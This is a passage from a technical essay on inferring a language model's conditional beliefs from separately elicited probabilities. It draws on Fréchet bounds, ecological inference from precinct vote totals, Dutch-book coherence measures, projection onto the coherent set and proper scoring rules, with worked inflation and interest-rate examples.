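With more claims, the feasible joint distributions form a many-sided region that is hard to average over directly. *A Simulation-Based Approach to Decision Making with Partial Information* (Montiel and Bickel, 2012) samples from this region at random. The algorithm starts at any feasible distribution, picks a random direction, moves to a random point within the region along that line, and repeats. Montiel and Bickel offer this as a way to test how much a decision depends on the unknown connections, and explicitly do not claim that all feasible distributions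 are equally likely.

Their caution is justified, because a uniform prior looks neutral but can favor a positive relationship between two claims. In the inflation example, it gives a 60 percent chance that the claims are positively related, since 0.42 to 0.6 makes up 60 percent of the range. The effect is much worse for unlikely claims. Suppose the model gives probability 0.01 to the head of the central bank resigning and 0.01 to a major earthquake in Chile. The joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.01, so the uniform prior has a mean of 0.005, which makes the probability of an earthquake given a resignation 0.5.

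### A known logical link

If B can't be true without A, as in the example where B was a fall in inflation of at least one percentage point, x must be 0.6. The meaning of the claims justifies this assumption, so anyone can check it. *Uncertainty Analysis in Statistical Matching* (Conti, Marella and Scanu) also studies how logical constraints reduce uncertainty, in its case about variables that no survey recorded together.

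The remaining assumption about the model is that its beliefs respect the link. Incoherent reports, such as the swapped pair of 0.6 and 0.7, refute this assumption, but coherent reports don't confirm it, because a model that has overlooked the link could just as well report 0.7 and 0.6.

### Narrowing the range without closing it

A researcher may be confident about the direction of a connection but not its strength. If falling inflation doesn't make a rate cut less likely in the model's estimate, x can't be below its value under independence, so its range shrinks to 0.42–0.60 and P(B given A) lies between 0.60 and 0.86. In the debt survey, the same assumption would have given a range of 21.1 to 40.6 percent for the overlap, which contains the true value of 28.0 percent.

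Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposes a way to use such judgements when questioning human experts. Whatever an expert is willing to state, in words or numbers, constrains the possible joint distributions. Druzdzel then uses these possible distributions to derive a distribution over the probability of interest. In our example, a uniform prior over the remaining range of 0.42–0.60 would have a mean of 0.51, and P(B given A) would average 0.73.

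Assumptions can also vary in strength. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, review a family of such assumptions from research on cause and effect, where nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Researchers can assume that the treatment harms nobody, or only that it harms at most a small share of people, ε. The equivalent here is that a rate cut without falling inflation has probability at most ε. If ε is 0, B implies A. If ε is 0.05, x lies between 0.55 and 0.60, and if ε is 0.3 or more, the assumption has no effect. If the model had given A a probability of only 0.5, B would have to be true without A at least 10 percent of the time, so no distribution could satisfy both the data and the assumption that ε = 0.05. In such cases, Hashimoto and colleagues advise researchers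 to withdraw or revise the assumption.

A further option is to put the strength of the connection into one parameter and vary it. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Multi-Agent RL for Interpretability and Probabilistic Decision Making*, use a parameter J that is −1 at the lower Fréchet bound L, 0 at independence and 1 at the upper bound U:

x = −J(1 − J)/2 × L + (1 − J²) × ab + J(1 + J)/2 × U

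With the model's two answers, this simplifies to x = 0.42 + 0.15J + 0.03J². A J of 0.5 gives 0.50, and a J of −0.5 gives 0.35. The formula can give impossible values for unlikely claims. If both claims have probability 0.1, a J of −0.5 gives a joint probability of −0.005. Drawing one straight line from the lower bound to independence and another from there to the upper bound avoids this problem. The effect of a "uniform" prior also depends on the scale, since spreading J evenly from −1 to 1 gives x a mean of 0.43, while spreading x evenly between its bounds gives 0.45.

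Assuming a correlation can also turn the range into a single estimate. Montiel and Bickel calculate that with marginals of 0.7 and 0.6, the rank correlation can only lie between −0.36 and 0.54, so an analyst could not consistently assume a "strong" correlation of 0.8. Their equations reduce to a correlation of 3(x − 0.42), where x is the probability that both events occur, so each permitted correlation determines one joint distribution.

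### One number or a range?

The best argument for a point estimate is that people eventually have to act, and many methods for choosing an action need a single joint distribution. A default such as independence is also easy to state and reproduce, and a critic can see exactly what to dispute. Bounds can be too wide to help, as with the ten claims at 0.9, whose joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

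However, the choice of default can change which action is chosen. In Pittarelli's example, an object drawn from a container is black with probability 0.7 and spherical with probability 0.6, and someone must guess both its colour and its shape. Correctly guessing "white sphere" pays 540, and wrongly guessing it costs 50. Under maximum entropy, a white sphere has probability 0.18, so this guess has the highest expected value, 56. But the marginals also allow there to be no white spheres, in which case the guess always loses 50. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case expected value instead leads to "black cylinder", whose expected value is between 0.1 and 3.4. Pittarelli warns that this rule can be too pessimistic, since following it means choosing an action worth between 4.8 and 6.0 over one worth between 4.7 and 950.

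*Approximating Joint Probability Distributions Given Partial Information* (Montiel and Bickel, 2013) compares several defaults in a more realistic case. An oil company has six possible wells, and its experts have estimated the chance of oil in each and the connection between each pair. Each well loses money on average on its own, so an analyst who assumed independence would drill none. Under maximum entropy, which respects the pairwise estimates, the best plan starts with well 3. The paper also tests the "analytic centre", the feasible distribution with the largest product of atom probabilities, which gives x = 0.434 in the inflation example. The plan based on it starts with well 2. Averaged over four million feasible distributions, the maximum-entropy plan was worth $13.3 million and the analytic-centre plan $14.7 million.

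That comparison favours rules that pick a distribution near the middle of the feasible region, because Montiel and Bickel sampled the region uniformly. But their explanation of the difference doesn't depend on the sampling. The experts had judged well 4 to be independent of each other well individually, and had given no estimates for larger combinations because that was too much work. Maximum entropy filled in the missing estimates by assuming independence, so its plan never drills well 4. The analytic-centre plan drills it if at least four earlier wells have struck oil. In *Exploring the Accuracy of Joint-Distribution Approximations Given Partial Information* (2019), Montiel and Bickel again found that other rules represented the feasible distributions better than maximum entropy.

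A point estimate can also hide how much is unknown. Zhang and Chambers (2018), in *Minimal inference from incomplete 2 × 2-tables*, discuss data from trials of coronary bypass grafts in which an outcome was present in 32 cases, absent in 54 and missing in 24. Depending on the missing cases, the true share with the outcome could be anything from 29 to 51 percent. Assuming that the missing cases resemble the others gives 37 percent, and would still give 37 percent if 104 cases were missing instead of 24. Zhang and Chambers therefore start from the range that the data support and add outside beliefs afterwards. For a model's separate answers, this means reporting the range of 0.3 to 0.6 first, and then 0.42 or 0.60 with the assumption behind it.

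The range is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a borrower will choose a variable-rate mortgage only if the model's probability of a rate cut, given falling inflation, is above 0.65. The decision changes at x = 0.455, a correlation of about 0.1, so the borrower needs to find out whether the model's beliefs imply a correlation above this modest level. If the threshold were 0.9, no feasible joint distribution would reach it, and the borrower could reject the mortgage without assuming anything about how the two claims are related.

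## Can answers given in many contexts reveal a conditional belief?

A single pair of answers leaves a wide range of conditional beliefs open, but a researcher can ask for the same two probabilities again after showing the model different background texts. Suppose that whenever a text makes the model more confident that inflation will fall, the model also gives a rate cut a higher probability. This pattern suggests but does not prove that the model treats falling inflation as evidence for a rate cut. Social scientists have debated this kind of conclusion for decades, because they often know how whole districts voted but not how individuals did. Their problem, called *ecological inference*, is to estimate how two variables are related within groups from each group's separate totals.

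### Inferring votes from precinct totals

Ballots in American elections are secret, but each precinct (a small voting district) publishes its totals, and the census records its racial make-up. Let x be the share of a precinct's voters who are Black, and y the share of its votes that went to a certain candidate. (The letter x no longer stands for a joint probability.) Every vote came either from a Black voter or from someone else, so

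y = xβ₁ + (1 − x)β₀

Here β₁ is the candidate's share of the vote among the precinct's Black voters, and β₀ is the share among its other voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this equation the accounting identity and prove that it holds exactly in every precinct. But it has two unknowns. Cho and Manski (2008) point out in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* that more precincts don't help on their own, because each one adds another equation and two more unknowns.

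Many early studies correlated the totals across areas and treated the result as a fact about individuals. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 census to show how misleading this can be, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.946 across nine regions of the United States, but 0.203 among individuals. The correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate even changed sign, from −0.619 across regions to 0.118 among individuals. About 10 percent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of people born in the country, yet regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Inferring individual behaviour from such correlations became known as the ecological fallacy.

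In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published bounds on a conditional probability that hold without any assumptions. These are the Fréchet bounds, applied to one area at a time, with x as P(A), y as P(B) and β₁ as P(B given A). Duncan and Davis used the example of Chicago in 1940, where 6.7 percent of employed women were nonwhite and 8.2 percent worked in domestic service. Those totals imply that between 1.6 and 8.8 percent of the white women were in domestic service, but the share for nonwhite women could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

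The same year, the statistician Leo Goodman worked out when a regression gives the right answer. If β₁ and β₀ are the same in every precinct, the accounting identity describes a straight line. Its height is β₀ at x = 0 and β₁ at x = 1, so a researcher can estimate both by fitting a line to the precincts' totals. Goodman warned that this works only "in very special circumstances" and did not recommend doing it routinely.

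Cho and Manski use two precincts to show how much the result depends on this constancy assumption. In the first, 30 percent of voters are Black and 60 percent of all voters choose the Democrat. In the second, the figures are 45 and 51 percent. Under constancy, the Democrat won 19 percent of Black voters and 78 percent of white voters. If we instead assume that race makes no difference within a precinct, 60 percent of both groups chose the Democrat in the first precinct and 51 percent in the second. The Democrat's share of all Black voters is then 54 percent instead of 19. David Freedman and colleagues proposed this alternative, the *neighbourhood model*, in 1991 to show that the assumptions determine the answer.

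The regression does not need β₁ and β₀ to be constant across precincts. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2026) shows that they may vary as long as the variation is unrelated to x. Even this weaker condition often fails. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the largest Black populations, so a regression would suggest that Black voters favoured him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 percent of Black voters said they had voted for Wallace. Kuriwaki and McCartan attribute the pattern to white voters, who supported Wallace more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black.

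In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with Duncan and Davis's bounds. King's method lets β₁ and β₀ differ between precincts but assumes that all the pairs come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. It also keeps every precinct's estimates within the Duncan–Davis bounds, whereas regression can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative share of the vote. But King's method still requires β₁ and β₀ to be unrelated to x, and Cho and Manski report that in most simulations it gives almost the same results as ordinary regression.

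### From precincts to prompts

No published study appears to have applied these methods to a language model's reports, so extending them from precincts to prompts is an untested derivation. Dixon comes closest, by treating the recovery of beliefs from the probabilities of phrases as an inverse problem in which different states can produce the same phrases. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) uses "ecological fallacy" in a different sense, to mean processing texts without regard to who wrote them.

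Each background text c takes the place of a precinct. In one session, the researcher puts the text in the prompt and asks for the probability of A, which gives x. In another session with the same text, the researcher asks for the probability of B, which gives y. If the model has a joint distribution for A and B after reading the text, B's probability is the sum of the probabilities of "A and B" and "B without A". Writing each of these as a marginal times a conditional gives the accounting identity again:

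y = x P(B given A, c) + (1 − x) P(B given not-A, c)

Suppose A is again the claim that inflation will fall and B the claim that the central bank will cut its interest rate. The texts are news reports about energy prices. The table shows a model's answers (invented for illustration) and the Duncan–Davis bounds they imply.

| Energy prices in the text | x = P(A) | y = P(B) | P(B given A, c) | P(B given not-A, c) |
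|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Falling | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0 to 1 |

The three points lie exactly on the line y = 0.3 + 0.5x. Under constancy, the model's probability of a rate cut is therefore 0.8 if inflation falls and 0.3 if it doesn't. With steady energy prices, for example, these values give a rate-cut probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

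A model might instead connect energy prices directly with rate cuts, perhaps because it associates cheap energy with a weak economy. Once it has read a report, it treats inflation and the rate cut as independent. It gives a rate cut a probability of 0.55 after the report of steady prices, and 0.40 and 0.70 after the other two, whether or not inflation falls. This is the neighbourhood model, and it also fits all six answers perfectly. A regression would still give conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, although falling inflation does not raise this model's probability of a rate cut in any of the three contexts.

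Many other models also fit. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, study the case where both conditional probabilities change linearly with x. For the six answers, this gives

P(B given not-A, c) = 0.3 + wx

P(B given A, c) = 0.8 − w(1 − x)

The terms containing w cancel in the accounting identity, so the answers provide no evidence for one value of w over another. Constancy corresponds to w = 0, and independence within each context corresponds to w = 0.5. The conditional probabilities stay between 0 and 1 in all three contexts for any w from −0.25 to 0.875. Supposing that inflation falls changes the probability of a rate cut by 0.5 − w, which could be anything from an increase of 0.75 to a decrease of 0.375.

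If we assume only that P(B given A, c) is the same in every context, it must lie in all three of its ranges in the table, and so between 0.625 and 0.875. Every value in that range remains possible if P(B given not-A, c) can vary. We get the single value of 0.8 only if both conditionals are constant. The range comes entirely from the text about falling energy prices, because the bounds on P(B given A, c) tend to narrow as A becomes more probable. At x = 1, y would equal the conditional probability, so eliciting y would be the same as asking for the conditional probability directly.

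### When a text affects B only through A

Constancy holds if the text affects the probability of a rate cut only by changing the probability that inflation falls. A report of a banking crisis would violate this because it makes a cut more likely whether or not inflation falls. A text can also violate it by suggesting why inflation would fall. If inflation falls because oil is cheap, the central bank may see little reason to cut, but if it falls because people have stopped spending, a cut is likely.

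Unlike researchers who study elections, those who study language models can write the contexts themselves. For instance, they could keep a text the same except for one sentence stating how many out of ten forecasters expect inflation to fall. This makes constancy more plausible, but the model may still treat the forecasters' views as evidence about the state of the economy, and so about interest rates.

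Three or more contexts can show that constancy is false. If the answer for a rate cut with steady energy prices had been 0.65 instead of 0.55, no straight line would pass through all three points. In *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, Moon (2025) rejected a constancy restriction this way with exam results from Rhode Island school districts. Without any restriction, the bounds on pass-rate gaps between groups of students were very wide.

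Points on a straight line don't confirm constancy, and no set of answers can rule out independence within each context. Moon goes further and argues that, without other restrictions, aggregate data never identify even the sign of an effect on the whole population. That seems too strong, because if some precincts had only Black voters and the rest had none, the precinct totals would show how each group voted.

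### Do more contexts help?

If constancy does hold, extra contexts are very useful. *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference* (Forcina, 2025) examines what can be inferred about the cells of a single table from its totals. A standard approach would be to choose the connection between the two variables that makes the observed totals most probable. Forcina proved that this method favours the most extreme connections the totals allow, which for two yes/no variables are the two ends of the Fréchet bounds. A larger sample does not remove this error.

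Forcina also simulated elections in which 60 polling stations had the same conditional probabilities. One of these probabilities was 0.49, and the method estimated it as 0.44 from the 60 separate sets of totals. Merging the stations into a single table produced an estimate of 0.94.

More data cannot make up for a false assumption, though. Pavía and Forcina (2026), in *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie–Read power divergence*, still assume that the conditionals are constant across polling stations. They criticise an alternative that drops this assumption and instead chooses, for each station, the conditional probabilities closest to uniform. As the number of voters grows, this alternative generally converges on the table its rule selects, which need not be the true one. Applying maximum entropy to a model's answers has the same weakness.

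The range of P(A) across contexts also matters. If every text leaves P(A) between 0.45 and 0.55, the researcher has to extend the line a long way to reach x = 1, and small errors in the answers become large errors in the estimate. Adding a few extreme texts widens the range but can make the estimate worse. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts that met the regression's condition, with a true β₁ of 0.508. Regression gave 0.509 and King's method 0.511. They then added one precinct with x = 0.9 whose Black voters all supported the candidate. The true value rose only to 0.53, but the regression estimate was more than 40 percentage points too high, and King's method did little better. In a study of a language model, a single article that makes A very likely and also changes the model's beliefs about B could have the same effect.

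Researchers should also choose the texts before they see the answers. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proved that someone who draws the boundaries of three or more zones after seeing the data can produce almost any correlation between two variables' zone averages. In one simulated map of 400 small areas, two variables had a correlation of 0.35. By grouping those areas into 20 connected zones in different ways, Huang obtained correlations from −0.95 to 1.00. The theorem is about dividing up a fixed population, and a collection of prompts is not a fixed population. But anyone who tries hundreds of texts and keeps only some has a similar freedom to produce the slope they want.

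### Assumptions weaker than constancy

We can weaken constancy by assuming it only among groups that are alike in other respects. McCartan and Kuriwaki note that without such adjustments, the regression's condition would imply that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county. They therefore add *covariates*, other characteristics of each precinct, and assume that β₁ and β₀ are unrelated to x among precincts with the same covariates.

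For a language model, a natural covariate is its probability of a recession, z, elicited in another session with the same text. The expected value of y is then

x f₁(z) + (1 − x) f₀(z)

where f₁ and f₀ are the average conditional probabilities of a rate cut among contexts with that value of z. For a given z this is still a straight line in x, so the researcher can fit a regression in which the line's slope and height depend on z.

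Adjusting for covariates can remove the variation the regression needs. In the 1968 example, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider adjusting for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. This makes the assumption more believable, but the share is so closely related to the Black population in 1968 that the estimates would be very unstable. Likewise, if every text that makes falling inflation more likely also makes a recession more likely, adjusting for the recession leaves little variation in the probability of falling inflation.

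Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, avoid point estimates and assume only the direction of certain effects. In our example, we could make two such assumptions:

- Within the contexts, falling inflation does not on average make a rate cut less likely.
- Texts that favour falling inflation do not on average go with lower conditional probabilities of a rate cut.

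Under the two assumptions, if the three contexts have equal weight, P(B given A) for the contexts combined lies between 0.61 and 0.80. The lower end is its value under independence within each context, and the upper end is its value under constancy. Without the two assumptions, the range would be 0.37 to 0.93.

It is even enough to assume that the two effects have the same sign, which Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement. In the example, the probability of a rate cut rose with x, so the two effects cannot both be negative. Using this assumption with county totals, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that between 61 and 81 percent of Democrats were vaccinated against Covid-19, compared with 33 to 56 percent of Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67 percent narrower than it was without the assumption. The assumption was plausible because the two effects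 had the same sign in about a million individual health records.

In the inflation example, the effects could easily have opposite signs. A sudden rise in oil prices makes falling inflation less likely, but it may also make a rate cut more likely by raising the risk of a recession. After such a shock, the model could still assign a higher probability to a cut given that inflation falls than given that it doesn't.

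Researchers can also keep the regression estimate and ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change a decision. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted a sensitivity analysis of this kind from research on cause and effect. They recommend it over their own statistical test of the assumption, which has limited power to detect violations.

A simple version uses the parameter w from the three-context example. The borrower in the earlier mortgage example needs P(B given A) above 0.65. With steady energy prices, this probability is 0.8 − 0.5w, so the decision changes if w exceeds 0.3. The model's probability of a rate cut without falling inflation would then differ by more than 0.18 between the reports of rising and falling energy prices. The borrower has to judge whether energy news could have such a large direct effect.

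Jiang and colleagues instead use the Duncan–Davis bounds to limit w. They tested their method on 459 datasets where the true values were known, keeping only those that met their conditions. On average, their ranges were about 45 percent narrower than Duncan and Davis's and contained the true value more than 97 percent of the time. The published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* expanded the collection to 8,430 datasets.

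Point estimates have a worse record. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on election data where the truth was known. All of them tended to overestimate how differently racial groups voted and to underestimate how many people split their votes between parties. Both errors exaggerate how strongly two variables are connected. If background texts affect models the way neighbourhoods affect voters, a regression on a model's answers would also exaggerate how much its probability of B depends on A.

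### How reports differ from votes

Precincts together make up an electorate, so analysts know how much weight to give each one, but prompts have no natural weights. A model's conditional belief without any text need not equal any weighted average of its conditional beliefs after reading various texts. The regression recovers that belief only if the constancy assumption also holds for the prompt without a text.

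A model's reports also contain more random error than vote counts do. Errors in either x or y make the estimates less precise, and errors in x also flatten the line. Suppose a researcher used many texts with the same spread of probabilities as the three in the example, and each reported x had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope would drop from 0.5 to about 0.43, so P(B given A) would appear to be 0.76 instead of 0.80. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' stated probabilities are poorer measures of their underlying beliefs, so the flattening is probably worse for those models. Averaging each text's answers over several sessions would reduce the flattening.

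A model's reports can also violate the accounting identity if they are incoherent, whereas vote totals always satisfy it because each total counts the same voters. When two claims are logically unrelated, some pair of conditional probabilities always satisfies the identity, but the model might not report that pair if asked. Suppose that after reading about steady energy prices, the model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.8 if inflation falls and 0.6 if it doesn't. With P(A) = 0.5, the identity requires P(B) to be 0.70, but the model's separate answer was 0.55. No joint distribution fits these four reports, so the regression has no single set of conditional beliefs to recover.

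## What if no joint distribution fits the reported probabilities?

Asking for the two conditional probabilities exposed the contradiction among the model's four answers about steady energy prices. The separate answers for falling inflation (A) and a rate cut (B) could not have revealed it, because any probabilities of logically independent events fit some joint distribution. *Probabilistic squares and hexagons of opposition under coherence* (2017) shows that the coherent reports for n such events fill the whole cube [0, 1]^n. A model could therefore assign probabilities to a thousand such events at random and still be coherent.

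A test of coherence therefore needs events with known logical links. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use three kinds of link in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and so must those of several claims of which exactly one is true. If each claim in a chain implies the next, the probabilities can't decrease from one claim to the next.

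Another test is to ask the model for P(A), P(B) and P(A and B) and check the answers against the Fréchet bounds, which show whether the three are compatible. Hess and Levine (2024) plot the answers as a point (P(A), P(B), P(A and B)) in a cube in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. The coherent points form a tetrahedron with one corner for each atom: (1, 1, 1) for "both", (1, 0, 0) for "A only", (0, 1, 0) for "B only" and (0, 0, 0) for "neither". On each face, one of the four atoms has probability zero. The tetrahedron takes up a sixth of the cube, so three answers drawn uniformly at random from the cube would be coherent one time in six.

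The same picture holds for any list of events. Each atom gives a corner, with a 1 for each event that is true in that atom and a 0 for each event that is false. The *coherent set* is all weighted averages of these corners, with the atoms' probabilities as the weights.

### De Finetti's theorem and the arbitrage profit

Suppose a model's stated probabilities are prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets that pay 1 if an event occurs. A *Dutch book* is a collection of such bets that makes a profit whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example with two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a bettor can sell the model both bets for 1.1 and will pay out exactly 1. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the reported probabilities are incoherent. A researcher can therefore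 test coherence without waiting to see which events occur.

Andrews and Sarkar use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it, and let pᵢ be the reported probability. As before, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The *arbitrage profit* is

max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [min over atoms j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)]

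The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst case, and the bettor chooses the stakes that make it as large as possible. Without a limit on the total stake, the bettor could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. A second linear programme gives the same number:

min over distributions π of [max over events i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|]

The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest amount d such that changing each report by at most d can make them all coherent. If some joint distribution comes within d of every report, then the expected profit per unit staked under that distribution is at most d, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. The reverse inequality follows from the minimax theorem, which allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof and credits the result to earlier work.

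Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with an especially incoherent set of forecasts for a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model assigned probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These ranges don't overlap, so the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should have been 0.7833, but the model assigned it 0.8167. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, which leaves a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or 0.0111.

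The second programme gives the same answer. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which a joint distribution can fit. Rounding can't explain the incoherence. The reported probabilities have four decimal places, so rounding changed each one by at most 0.00005 and couldn't have created a larger profit than that.

Conditional probabilities fit into the same scheme if the bettor gets the stake back whenever the condition is false. For the four answers about steady energy prices, the bettor can buy one unit of "rate cut" at 0.55 and sell one unit each of "cut if inflation falls" at 0.8 and "cut if it doesn't" at 0.6. Also selling 0.2 units of "inflation falls" at 0.5 makes the profit 0.15 in all four atoms. The stakes total 3.2 units, so the arbitrage profit is 0.15/3.2, or about 0.047.

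Forecasts can be poor even when the arbitrage profit is zero. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. The profit also depends on which events the researcher asks about. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, so profits from different sets of events are hard to compare.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

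Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 0.5 probability of becoming head of the central bank. At most one can get the job. Any two of these probabilities are compatible because they sum to 1, but all three sum to 1.5, so no joint distribution fits them. At these probabilities, a bettor could sell a bet on each candidate that pays 1/3 if that candidate gets the job. The bettor would collect 0.5 in total and pay out at most 0.33, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.17. The smallest correction lowers each probability to 1/3.

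Checking every group of three would catch this case but miss a similar one with four candidates at a third each. Any three of those probabilities sum to 1, but all four sum to 1.33. In general, n mutually exclusive events, each given probability 1/(n − 1), pass every check on fewer than n of them.

Dragonevskiy considers a bettor who can combine bets on at most k claims. The largest profit this bettor can guarantee measures the worst violation within any group of at most k claims. This profit never falls as k increases, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once the bettor can combine all the claims. Small groups take much less computation to check. Twenty logically independent claims have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each triple has only eight atoms. Since the full check is NP-hard, a researcher with a large set of claims may have to check only small groups. Passing those checks shows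 only that the probabilities within each small group are consistent.

### Allowing a tolerance

When the reports are incoherent, the identified set is empty, so it gives no bounds on the joint or conditional probabilities. An analyst can recover some bounds by widening each report into a range, as with rounded answers, except that here the analyst chooses the tolerance and states it. We know from the second programme that the smallest tolerance at which any joint distribution fits is the arbitrage profit.

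For example, suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to falling inflation, 0.6 to a rate cut and 0.24 to both together. The Fréchet lower bound on the probability of both is 0.3, so the third answer is too low by 0.06. Lowering the first two answers by 0.02 each and raising the third by 0.02 removes the contradiction. The table shows how the conditional probability changes as the tolerance grows.

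| Tolerance | P(B given A) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | No distribution fits |
| 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.57 |

At a tolerance of 0.02 we get a single value only because we have loosened the reports just enough for one distribution to fit. This apparent point identification is not evidence that the reports are accurate. A better tolerance would reflect how far the reports could plausibly be off, judging by how much the model's answers vary between sessions or wordings.

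Some conclusions hold over a wide range of tolerances. In this example, falling inflation makes a rate cut less likely in every distribution that fits, until the tolerance exceeds about 0.08. An analyst can report that threshold without having to choose a single tolerance.

Potyka and Thimm (2014), in *Consolidation of Probabilistic Knowledge Bases by Inconsistency Minimization*, use only the distributions that violate the reports least. The result depends on how they measure the total violation. If we minimise the largest change or the sum of squared changes in the example, each report changes by 0.02 and P(B given A) is 0.38. If we minimise the plain sum of the changes, any division of the 0.06 among the reports works, and P(B given A) can be anything from 0.34 to 0.43. Potyka and Thimm warn that minimising the plain sum can leave some reports with extreme violations. In *Probabilistic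 Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures* (2015), they use the least-violating distributions to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of other claims.

### Projecting onto the coherent set

Another approach is to replace the reports with the nearest coherent probabilities, their *projection* onto the coherent set. "Nearest" depends on the measure of distance. Hess and Levine compare several, which we can write with pᵢ for a reported probability and rᵢ for its replacement:

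- **Squared error:** Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)²
- **Binary KL divergence:** Σ[rᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ) ln((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))]
- **Transposed binary KL divergence:** the same formula with r and p exchanged

They prove that each measure has exactly one nearest coherent point, as long as some coherent point is at a finite distance. If the measure is the largest change, there can be several nearest points. The next table shows an example in which a model answers five questions about A and B. Hess and Levine calculated the two KL repairs, and the squared-error repair follows from the formula.

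| | Reported | Squared error | Binary KL | Transposed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| P(B given A) | | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Dividing the reported 0.10 for "A and B" by the reported 0.99 for A gives a conditional probability of B given A of 0.10. Dividing it by the sum of the reported probabilities for "A and B" and "A only" gives 0.20. All three repairs give a value above 0.20.

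Binary KL changed the 0.99 the least because it gives more weight to extreme reports. Squared error penalises a change from 0.50 to 0.55 as much as one from 0.94 to 0.99, but both KL measures penalise changes more heavily near 0 and 1. For instance, if the reported probabilities of a claim and its negation are 0.55 and 0.50, they sum to 1.05, as do 0.98 and 0.07, but the KL measures assign about six times as much incoherence to the second pair.

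Minimizing binary KL can't change a report of exactly 0 or 1, because any change would make the divergence infinite. So if a researcher enters a missing token probability as zero, this method will keep the mistaken zero and adjust the other reports to fit it.

Hess and Levine recommend binary KL for a forecaster who may have incoherent beliefs and expects a logarithmic score, and its transpose for combining independent sources of information. A logarithmic score penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose each report is the share of "yes" outcomes in its own set of independent trials. Minimising the transposed divergence, with each report weighted by its number of trials, then gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. The transpose would therefore suit token probabilities estimated by repeated sampling, provided a single coherent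 set of probabilities produced the samples. Hess and Levine also propose using such measures to train probes.

### A repair that scores better whatever happens

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their actual probability. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast by its squared distance from 1 if the event occurs and from 0 if it doesn't. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any continuous proper scoring rule and any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No forecast improves on a coherent one in this way. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that aren't sums of the penalties for individual events.

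We can check the theorem with the swapped answers from the first section, where the model gave 0.6 to any fall in inflation and 0.7 to a fall of at least one point. The nearest coherent pair by squared error is 0.65 for both.

| Outcome | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.7 | Penalty for 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of at least a point | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Smaller fall | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| No fall | 0.850 | 0.845 |

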